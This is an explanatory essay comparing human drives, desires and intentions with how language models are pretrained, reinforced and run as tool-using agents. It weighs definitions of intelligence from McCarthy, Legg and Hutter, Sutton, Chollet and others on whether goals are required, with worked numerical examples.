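# Does Intelligence Require Goals? Human Drives and Language Generation Compared

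## What do drive, goal and agency mean, and how does a language model produce text?

Humans have bodies to keep alive. Hunger, thirst, fear, wishes and plans push them towards some outcomes and away from others, and much of philosophy and psychology treats that push as part of what makes behaviour intelligent. Language models are neural networks that assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. They have no body to keep alive, yet they write fluently and solve problems that used to require trained people. Their success has revived the old question of whether intelligence requires goals, and the related question of whether words can mean anything when whatever produced them wanted nothing.

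A hiker who has walked for hours in the heat says to a stranger, "I would like some water." A language model given the words "I would like some" adds "water", producing the same sentence. The hiker has lost fluid and feels thirsty. She guesses that the stranger has a bottle and chooses words that will get her a drink. If the stranger doesn't hear, she will repeat herself or point at the bottle. The model's calculation over the preceding words gave "water" a high probability. Stating exactly what the hiker has and the model lacks, or may lack, requires distinguishing several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

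### Needs, drives, desires and goals

A need is a condition that a system must meet to keep existing or working. The hiker needs water whether or not she notices. A drive is an internal state, such as thirst, that arises from an unmet need and pushes behaviour towards meeting it. Needs can exist without drives. At high altitude, for example, a pilot may run dangerously short of oxygen and still feel well, because the urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide.

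A desire is a mental state that disposes its holder to bring something about. In the simplest theory, to desire something is just to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, but then a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Many philosophers therefore add belief to the definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), so that to desire water is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to get it. The hiker has this disposition even while she sleeps. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to what seems good, to attention or to learning from reward. *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* identifies wanting with lacking something one needs, which would seem to make the pilot want oxygen without any inkling of it. The dispositional definition distinguishes desire from need, which is an advantage when comparing humans with machines.

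A desire for water usually involves some mental representation of water, whereas a drive can be a simpler mechanism that represents nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour equally well in terms of drives instead of desires.

Intentions add commitment. The hiker may want to drink now and also want to save her last bottle for the summit. Once she intends to drink at the summit, she has settled the matter and can plan around it. The philosopher Donald Davidson at first held that an intention consists of a desire and a matching belief. Most philosophers of action now reject that reduction, largely because of Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as parts of partial plans that guide later reasoning. When the hiker speaks to the stranger, she also intends to get something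 across with her words, which is called a communicative intention.

A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards, changing as needed when the route to that outcome changes. Supplied goals come from outside, through an instruction or a task. A system has a goal of its own if nobody gave it that goal for the task at hand and the goal persists from one task to the next. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, makes a similar distinction between machines and organisms. An outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, while a living system's most basic goal, to remain viable, comes from its own organisation.

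A thermostat shows that something can have a goal and a need without any connection between them, and without a drive. Its goal, which somebody gave it, is to keep a room at 20 degrees. It also needs electricity to work, but it does nothing to secure a supply, even when its battery is failing.

Some bacteria need oxygen and swim towards water that contains more of it. Whether to call the chemistry that links the shortage to the swimming a "drive" is partly a matter of taste, but it functions as one. Few people would say the bacterium has a desire, and fewer would say it has a plan. A person has needs, drives, desires and plans, and can set one against another. A hunger striker, for example, needs food and feels the drive to eat, but intends not to.

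Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely being where something happens. The standard philosophical account reserves it for beings that act intentionally, which excludes bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a broader account that includes bacteria, because they regulate their exchange with their surroundings and so keep themselves in existence. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some work in artificial intelligence applies the word even to thermostats, but the paper reserves it for systems that deliberate with a model of the world. Which account suits AI systems is disputed.

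### Purpose as behaviour corrected by feedback

The idea that a thermostat has a goal owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

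In their example, a person who decides to lift a glass of water to the mouth selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles in a particular order. Negative feedback guides the movement. At each moment, the difference between the present state and the final one, called the error, controls what happens next. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is three degrees, and the heating runs until the error reaches zero. A torpedo that homes on its target works in the same way. A clock does not work this way because its hands move in an orderly fashion without heading towards any particular final condition.

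Feedback can also fail through overcorrection. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further on the other side and finally miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as a glass of water nears the mouth, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this feedback.

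The account is attractive because it explains purpose without requiring a mind or a cause that comes after its effect. The error that drives the behaviour already exists when the behaviour occurs. The account is still in use. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits it with showing that goal-directedness can be a structural property of a system.

Many philosophers find this account too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the first published critique, observed that the essay defines behaviour as any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object "behaves" when other objects move around it. Later critics focused on the notion of a goal. Ernest Nagel had refined the feedback idea into two criteria for a goal-directed system, that it can reach the goal from different starting points and that it returns to its course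 after disturbances. A marble in a bowl meets both criteria, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed up any side.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers one defence that requires a goal-directed system to have at least two independent forces that restore it. The mechanism that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water meets this requirement, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring more complexity does not help either, as a pendulum can be made endlessly more complicated without gaining a goal. Bedau concludes that a goal requires value, which is missing in the marble's case because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. Water is good for a plant, which can fare better or worse, but not for the whirlpool in a draining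 bath, even though the whirlpool would vanish without it.

The marble example is a weaker objection to the 1943 essay than to later accounts. Rosenblueth and colleagues limited purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and a marble's energy comes from the push. Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, one of which has a battery-powered electromagnet, are harder to exclude on that ground. Under Bedau's remedy, which requires a benefit, a steam engine's governor still counts as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use the engine. Separating a thermostat from a bacterium therefore also requires asking who benefits.

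Defining goals by feedback has another weakness, which appears when the goal is missing. A salmon swims towards the stream of its birth even if the stream has dried up and can no longer send a signal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes this as evidence that feedback alone cannot define goals, and adds that observed behaviour usually fits several possible goals. Okasha sees two alternatives. Either goal-directed systems share an inner state that represents the goal, or people project goals onto processes that merely remind them of their own striving. Tugby accepts a broader view of goals and counts house plants and thermostats as arguably goal-directed.

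Psychologists use a stricter test, which Anthony Dickinson devised to tell goal-directed behaviour from habit. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson also requires that the animal be able to learn that the food now depends on a different action. Goal-directed behaviour in this sense depends on what the system expects its actions to bring about and how much it values that outcome. Okasha finds the second requirement too demanding for animals in general. A thermostat fails both requirements, so it can have a goal in the feedback sense without showing goal-directed behaviour in the psychologists' sense.

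### From probabilities to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of tokens or more.

| Possible next token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next in the training text |
|---|---|---|
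| water | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| tea | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| help | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The right-hand column shows how the model learns. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text and at each position predicts the token that actually follows. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | text so far)

If the text continues with "water", the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the model had given "water" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to lower the loss.

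Averaged over many texts, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If writers continue the phrase with "water", "tea" and "help" in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of cases, the model in the table, whose probabilities match these frequencies, has an average loss of 1.03. A model that assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would average 1.26. Pretraining thus pushes the model towards estimating what people write in a given context, and the loss formula has no term for whether anyone is thirsty.

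To produce text, a program uses the probabilities to choose a token. It may always take the most likely one, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature increases the gaps between the probabilities, and raising it evens them out. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, "water" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and "help" falls to about 0.11. Another method, nucleus sampling, discards the least likely tokens before drawing one. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model, whose weights stay fixed throughout, computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the chosen token is one that marks the end.

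Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with a particular sample from it. The distinction matters for any discussion of wanting, because another run of the example may end the sentence in "tea" without any change in the model. A hiker who asked for tea the second time would have changed her mind or be joking.

### Training on reward, and acting through tools

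Most models that people use have gone through further training. Developers usually start with examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that receive more reward more likely. For a language model, an action is a token or a whole answer. The reward may be a score from a second network, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they prefer. It may also come from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly.

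Suppose a model writes four answers to a programming problem, and one passes the test. That answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. In one common method, the training program adjusts the probability of each answer's tokens according to how far its score is from the average. It raises the probability of the tokens in the successful answer with a strength of 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in each failed answer with a strength of 0.25. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that pass, including ones with long chains of intermediate steps that few people would write down.

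After pretraining, a language model's probabilities estimate what a writer would put next. Reinforcement learning makes them also reflect what earned reward, so "it only predicts text" no longer fully describes how training shaped the model. Lin stresses that reinforcement learning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter.

A language model's reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights, unlike a food pellet, which makes a rat less hungry. In ordinary use, the model receives no reward. Training on reward may give a model something that deserves to be called a goal, but being trained this way does not prove that it has one.

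A language model can act through a loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code around the model that controls how it is used. Suppose a user asks for a case of water by Friday. The model produces text in a format that the harness recognises as an order to an online shop. The harness sends the order, receives a reply that the water is out of stock, and adds that reply to the text. The model's next tokens depend on the reply and may form an order to another shop. The loop runs until the task is complete or the harness stops it.

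A language model connected to tools still predicts the next token at each step, but the combined system can do things that the model alone cannot. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

The water-ordering system also fits the feedback definition of a goal fairly well. It receives reports on the gap between the present state and the desired one, and it can try another route when one is blocked, which a thermostat cannot do. The user supplied the goal, and the system has no use for the water. Lin would call this competence at a task and reserve words such as "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified roles. Those who follow Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which allows attributing desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, would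 be more willing to use such words here.

### Three questions that arguments run together

Whether having goals is part of what "intelligence" means is a question about a concept. If intelligence is defined as skill at reaching goals, then nothing without goals can be intelligent, however good its answers, just as someone who never married cannot be a widow. An experiment could not overturn that conclusion. One would have to show that the definition handles cases badly, for instance that it excludes something that is plainly intelligent.

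Are drives causally needed to produce intelligent behaviour? Evidence from people whose drives have failed, and from machines that never had any, can settle much of this question. A cause need not be part of what it produces, just as an oven is not part of what bread is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction about personal autonomy, where relationships with other people may be causally necessary for someone to become autonomous without being part of what autonomy is. The people who wrote a language model's training text had drives such as thirst, and they wrote partly because of what they needed and wanted. The model's abilities could therefore depend on those people's drives even if the model runs without any of its own.

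Are drives, or the needs behind them, necessary for meaning and understanding? A system could produce every correct sentence about water without settling this question, which is about what the sentences mean to the system and to its readers.

The answers can differ because having a goal, having a drive and understanding words are different things. Someone who defines intelligence by goals can still deny that it requires drives, because a supplied goal, like the water-ordering system's, satisfies the definition. Someone else may grant that a language model is intelligent but insist that "water" means nothing to a system that can never go without it. Never having been thirsty may affect what a model understands, but it does not follow that the model cannot produce a correct calculation of how much fluid a dehydrated patient needs.

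## Is having goals part of what intelligence is?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical strength, money and luck. If a strong hiker and a weak one choose equally good routes, the strong one gets further, but they are equally intelligent under this definition.

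McCarthy thought that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, and that people, many animals and some machines have it. In his view, a program that performs impressively using only well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent". He also admitted that nobody had a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on human intelligence, because nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

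### A score for achieving goals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each turn, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but a good player will eventually notice if they are heavily biased and change the guess.

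The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far |
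| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to collect in μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ |

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Some weighting is unavoidable, because an infinite number of environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence.

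Suppose that only two environments exist, each with four rounds and two buttons. In the steady environment, the left button gives a reward of 0.25 every round. In the alternating environment, the button that gives 0.25 is left, then right, then left, then right. Suppose also that the shortest programs describing them are two and four bits long (real ones would be longer), which gives weights of 1/4 and 1/16. One policy always presses left. The other presses left in the first two rounds and keeps pressing left if the second press is rewarded. Otherwise, it presses left in the third round and right in the fourth.

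| Policy | Reward in steady environment | Reward in alternating environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.5 = 0.281 |
| Adjusting | 1 | 0.75 | 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.75 = 0.297 |

The adjusting policy scores only 0.016 higher because its extra 0.25 comes in the more complex environment. The same gain in the steady environment would have added four times as much. Similarly, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it gets a lot of reward in one complex environment and very little elsewhere.

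V is an expected total, so luck does not raise an agent's score. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Answering "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern may say "No" and survive, but "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer. No program can calculate K exactly, which limits the measure's practical use. Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

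They include goals because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent without an objective, and it would have no practical consequences. They grant that such an agent might still be intelligent "in an abstract sense." This is a good reason to include goals in a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires them.

### Sutton's case against language models

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, draws a much stronger conclusion from McCarthy's definition. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a system without goals is "just a behaving system" and not intelligent. Patel had suggested that imitating human text gives a language model a good "prior", meaning sensible first guesses that it could then improve through experience.

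Sutton replied that a system that learns throughout its life needs some way to tell, during ordinary interaction, whether it has just done the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right thing is whatever gets reward. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and no ground truth to check its statements against. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so without a ground truth, imitation cannot provide prior knowledge.

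Lacking a goal doesn't necessarily mean lacking a ground truth. Patel pointed out that pretraining has a ground truth of a sort, the token that actually comes next in the text. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, while a real prediction is about what the world will do in response. A hiker who asks for water and gets a shrug learns that asking didn't work. A language model may receive the same shrug as text, but according to Sutton it won't be surprised in any meaningful sense, because nothing in it will change.

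Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem sometimes writes that its approach is wrong and starts again. The model's weights don't change when it does this, and Sutton did not accept it as learning from the world. But lasting learning and having goals are separate. A person with severe amnesia may remember almost nothing from one conversation to the next and still reason well and pursue a purpose within each one.

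Sutton then asked Patel to agree that language models have no goals. Patel said that they have one, next-token prediction. Sutton said this isn't a goal because predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't change them or anything else in the world. Patel conceded that it isn't a goal about the external world. Sutton added that a system that just sits there predicting accurately doesn't have a goal.

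Sutton is right about pretraining. The feedback account of goals requires a system to steer something, and the model cannot steer training text that already exists. His point is weaker once people use the model, because the replies it gets from a user or an online shop depend on the tokens it produces. Still, when such a system orders a case of water, accurate prediction is a poor description of what it steers towards. Patel may have named the wrong goal, but the model could still have a different one.

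Patel's next example was a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton partly conceded the point. The consequences of a step in mathematics can be calculated, as in ordinary planning, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. Models working on mathematics "can have a goal to find the proof", he said, and people in some way give them that goal. This exception is large, and in 2026 it came to include problems that mathematicians had left open for decades. It also changes the objection, because if people can give a model a goal in mathematics, then models elsewhere lack knowledge of what their actions lead to, not the capacity to have a goal.

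In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton again called having a goal a central part of intelligence. He still treated mathematics as a special case, because its rules fix what follows from each step. He said the field lacked a system that learns a model of the world for itself and then plans with it. He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent, capable use of language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

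The 2026 estimate that command of language gives language models a fifth of intelligence is hard to reconcile with the 2025 position that goals are essential to intelligence and the models have none. Under that position, the models would have no intelligence. For the estimate to be right, either part of intelligence must not require goals or the models must have some. McCarthy's remark that programs can be "somewhat intelligent" fits the estimate better than a sharp line between intelligent systems and those that merely behave.

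In a 2016 note summarised in Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. A resident will find it more useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the house warm, while a technician repairing it will find it more useful to think about its mechanism. Following Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, Sutton concluded that a system is goal-seeking if people understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. According to mkschleg's *sutton2020john*, a 2020 journal version adds this condition to McCarthy's definition.

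By that test, whether a language model has a goal depends partly on who is looking at it and why. A programmer who gives a coding system a failing test can predict much of what it will do from the outcome alone, since it will probably keep changing the code until the test passes. An engineer investigating why the same system garbles accented letters will instead look at how it splits text into tokens. For a model that has only been pretrained and is continuing a random web page, it's hard to name an outcome that would help anyone predict what it will write. Sutton's earlier test therefore gives different results for different uses of a model, whereas the verdict in the interview was the same for all uses except mathematics.

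### Is reward enough?

Sutton also co-wrote the 2021 paper *Reward is enough* with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. His lecture slides quote its hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, a squirrel whose only reward is nuts would get more of them in a real forest if it could see well, judge distances, remember where the nuts are and avoid rivals. In a rich enough world, pursuing one simple reward could thus call for most of the abilities that people associate with intelligence.

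In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton clarified that the hypothesis means reward is enough to specify the problem, but not to solve it. An agent also needs a model of its world, and the need to get reward drives the agent to build one.

Critics have mostly questioned whether reward is enough. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the paper offers no specific evidence and repeatedly states that known solutions are consistent with its thesis. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes that reward expressed as a single number can underpin all intelligence, natural and artificial.

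Even if reward is enough to produce intelligence, it may not be necessary. Language models are evidence for another route, since they acquire fluent language and a great deal of knowledge in pretraining, which reduces prediction error without rewarding any action. A defender could answer that reducing error is a kind of reward, and Patel did call early pretraining "very short-horizon RL" (reinforcement learning). But if anything that training improves counts as reward, every trained system maximises reward, including a spam filter, and the claim that intelligence needs reward no longer rules anything out.

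Sutton told AIhub that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". On that reading, the hypothesis depends on McCarthy's definition and so cannot support it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also questions whether reward maximisation is a good way to think about every goal. If it is not, a system might pursue a goal that no reward captures well.

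### Definitions that leave goals out

Researchers disagree about whether achieving goals is part of intelligence. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers, many of them in language technology, machine learning and neuroscience, between November 2024 and January 2025. About 55 per cent considered goal achievement relevant to their idea of intelligence, compared with 86 per cent for generalisation and 83 per cent each for adaptability and reasoning. The survey described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives, which would include objectives set by someone else.

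Only 29 per cent of the respondents regarded the language models of that time as intelligent, but goals don't seem to have been their main consideration. Some 32 per cent said the models lacked goal achievement, while 59 per cent said they lacked reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a commentary in *Nature*, reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that present AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

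François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games to reach that level and the other needed ten million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The definition does not depend on what the learner wants. A skill still needs a standard of success, such as winning, but whoever sets the task can provide it.

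*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) examines five definitions of intelligence, including Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's. It argues that an agent satisfies all of them if it has motivation, predicts, grasps causes and learns from experience, and that prediction alone satisfies none of them. Neither claim shows that motivation is necessary, because a system might satisfy a definition with some of these properties but not motivation. For Legg and Hutter's definition, the paper also takes motivation to be only "setting a goal", which a user can do.

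Another group of definitions replaces goals with prediction or compression. Better prediction allows shorter files, because a good compressor gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, ideally −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. Encoding the last word of the hiker's sentence takes about 1.49 bits on average with the model whose probabilities matched what people write, and about 1.82 with the one that put "water" at 80 per cent. *Paper Summary*, an outline of Legg and Hutter's work, lists compression among the proposed tests of machine intelligence.

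Predicting accurately and achieving a goal are sometimes the same thing. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses Gamez's proposal that they are the same ability in AI agents. If a system has a single goal and its output is its prediction, then its accuracy measures its success. The paper doubts that this holds once a system has many goals or creates new ones. For instance, a perfect rain forecast is useful to a farmer and to a couple planning an outdoor wedding, but neither can decide what to do from the forecast alone. Others object that prediction without action is too passive. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) reports Pezzulo, Parr and Friston's view that passive generative AI lacks the closed loop with the world that real sense-making requires.

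*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) responds to the objection that intelligence requires goals. Its measure is meant to capture the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without requiring anyone to specify them. The paper suggests that people judging intelligence informally first dismiss things like rivers and rocks, which have too little capacity. They then look for many different correct responses across situations, and discount responses that only rephrase earlier ones. Judging responses as correct requires a standard of success, even though the system need not be aiming at anything.

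Other proposals start from the conditions under which a system works. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests giving task success a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, which focuses on systems that operate with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) finds Legg and Hutter's definition hard to apply without a well-defined environment, goal or reward, and proposes another based on analogy.

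In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, clearly separates intelligence from motives. He argues that the neocortex (the large outer layer of the human brain) learns a model of the world, while older parts of the brain supply hunger, fear and other drives. The model contains no motives, just as a map doesn't specify where anyone should travel. Hawkins concludes that engineers could build the model without the drives, but would still have to give the machine some goals for it to do anything.

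A map is a model but isn't intelligent, so intelligence must require more than having a model. Hawkins thinks the ability to learn a model is what matters. Legg and Hutter would add that nobody could observe intelligence in a model that was never used. But a model can be useful without a drive, since someone can use it to answer a question.

### Whose goals count?

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for what the agent wants. They place no limits on how the agent works inside, so it could be a person pushing buttons or a program that prints the digits of a number. The environment supplies the reward and determines when it arrives, so any preference for early over late reward also comes from the environment. In the two-button example, the policy that always presses left ignores reward and still scores 0.281.

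That result may look like an accident, and *Intelligence as Useful Structure* criticises definitions like this one for not identifying what internal organisation separates intelligent from accidental success. Including a range of environments partly addresses this problem. If we add a third environment in which only the right button pays, the policy that always presses left collects nothing there. The adjusting policy collects 0.25 on its last press, and a better one would switch sooner. Across a very wide range of environments, an agent can do well only if its actions depend on signs of what pays. A high score therefore requires goal-directed behaviour in the feedback sense, but the goal can come from outside the agent.

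People show the same separation. A court interpreter can convey both sides' arguments accurately without caring who wins. She has other goals, such as earning a fee, and would not have come to court without them. Those goals explain why she is working but not what makes her translation good. The same translation would be just as good from an interpreter who works for love of the language. A machine can start work without such goals because somebody can switch it on.

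Legg and Hutter considered telling an agent its goal in words, but decided against it because the method assumes a good command of language, and even dogs and cats do not respond well to explanations. They used a reward signal instead. A language model does have a good command of language, so a user can give it a goal in a sentence.

Sutton's own description of reinforcement learning doesn't require ownership either. He told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. The chess program's designers chose its reward, yet Sutton treats the program as having a goal. He also explained that capturing a piece raises the program's estimate of its chance of winning, which immediately reinforces the move. A system can therefore work towards intermediate outcomes that nobody listed for it, and these get their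 value from the goal it was given.

Some definitions of intelligence require having goals of one's own. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described successful intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in life. Something that wants nothing from life can't be scored on that definition, even if it can prove many theorems. A person may also show intelligence in choosing what to pursue, for example by giving up a career that no longer suits her. A system with only supplied goals can notice that an instruction would defeat its user's purpose, but it can't judge whether a purpose suits its own life, because it has none. McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's measure do not include that kind of choice, so they give no reason to deny intelligence to a system whose every goal comes from someone else.

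## How do drives direct human thought, and what remains when they fail?

Hunger, fear, affection and curiosity keep giving people new goals, so they seldom need someone else to set one. One tradition in philosophy holds that reasoning would never lead to action without such drives. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he called reason "the slave of the passions", using "passions" to mean desires and emotions of every kind.

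Hume described two kinds of reasoning, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and one about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and the sum alone would not make him pay it. Knowing that a path leads to a spring makes no difference to a hiker who doesn't care about reaching water. If she does care, reasoning can redirect her, for example by showing that the spring is dry. Hume added that a passion doesn't represent the world as being one way or another, so it can't be true or false. Reasoning establishes what is true or false, so it can contradict a passion only if the passion rests on a mistaken belief.

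Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), objected that some desires come from reasoning. A woman who has just eaten may buy food because she knows she'll be hungry tomorrow. We can say she wants to have food tomorrow, but she may want it only because she sees that she has a reason to. A follower of Hume will answer that she must already care about her own future. The dispute is hard to settle by watching healthy people, since both sides expect her to buy the food. Brain injuries offer other evidence, because they sometimes remove most of a person's motivation but leave reasoning that an examiner can test.

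### Drive reduction and curious monkeys

To make motivation measurable, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in *Principles of Behavior* (1943) that the tendency to respond equals drive multiplied by habit strength. Habit determines what an animal does, and drive determines how vigorously. A rat that knows a maze perfectly but has no drive will stay where it is, because the product is zero. Hull also thought that animals learn through drive reduction. If turning left leads to food, and the food reduces the rat's hunger, the habit of turning left grows stronger.

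Experiments with monkeys soon challenged the theory. Harry Harlow and colleagues reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart a mechanical puzzle without a reward. When the experimenters later put food inside the puzzle, the monkeys made more mistakes. In 1953 Robert Butler shut monkeys in a box with two doors of different colours. They learned which door to push when the only reward was a 30-second view of the laboratory. It was also hard for the theory to explain why rats worked for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy and so cannot meet the need behind hunger.

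Some of Hull's followers replied that monkeys have an exploratory drive. But a drive arises from an unmet need, and nobody could say what the monkeys in the box lacked. If psychologists can add a new drive for every behaviour that bodily needs don't explain, the theory no longer rules out any behaviour. These experiments don't contradict Hume, who counted curiosity among the passions and never claimed that every passion comes from a bodily deficit.

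### Reward as a return to balance

A modern version of drive reduction avoids several of Hull's difficulties. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the body's regulation of conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each regulated condition has a set point, its ideal value. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points together, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

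D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

Here hᵢ is the current value of one bodily condition and h*ᵢ is its set point. The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises as the body gets further from balance. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1.

Suppose an animal is four units of energy below its set point and each meal supplies two units. The table compares one pair of exponents that meets the requirement with two pairs that don't.

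| Exponents | Drive before eating | Drive after one meal | Drive after two meals | Value of first meal | Value of second meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, m = 2 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| n = 2, m = 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| n = 2, m = 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.41 |

The first meal is worth more than the second only in the top row, where n is greater than m. When n and m are equal, the two meals are worth the same, and when m is greater, the second is worth more. In the top row, a third meal would overshoot the set point by two units and raise drive from 0 to 4, so its value would be −4.

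Because m must be greater than 1, one need reduces the value of meeting another. If the same animal is also three units short of water, its drive before eating is √(4⁴ + 3⁴), or about 18.4, and the first meal lowers it to about 9.8. The meal is now worth about 8.5 instead of 12, which fits the observation that a severe need makes other rewards less attractive. If m were 1, the lack of water would not affect the value of food. Setting both exponents to 1 turns drive into ordinary straight-line distance only when there is a single need, although Keramati and Gutkin make the remark without that restriction. With shortfalls of four and three, the formula would give 7, whereas the straight-line distance is 5.

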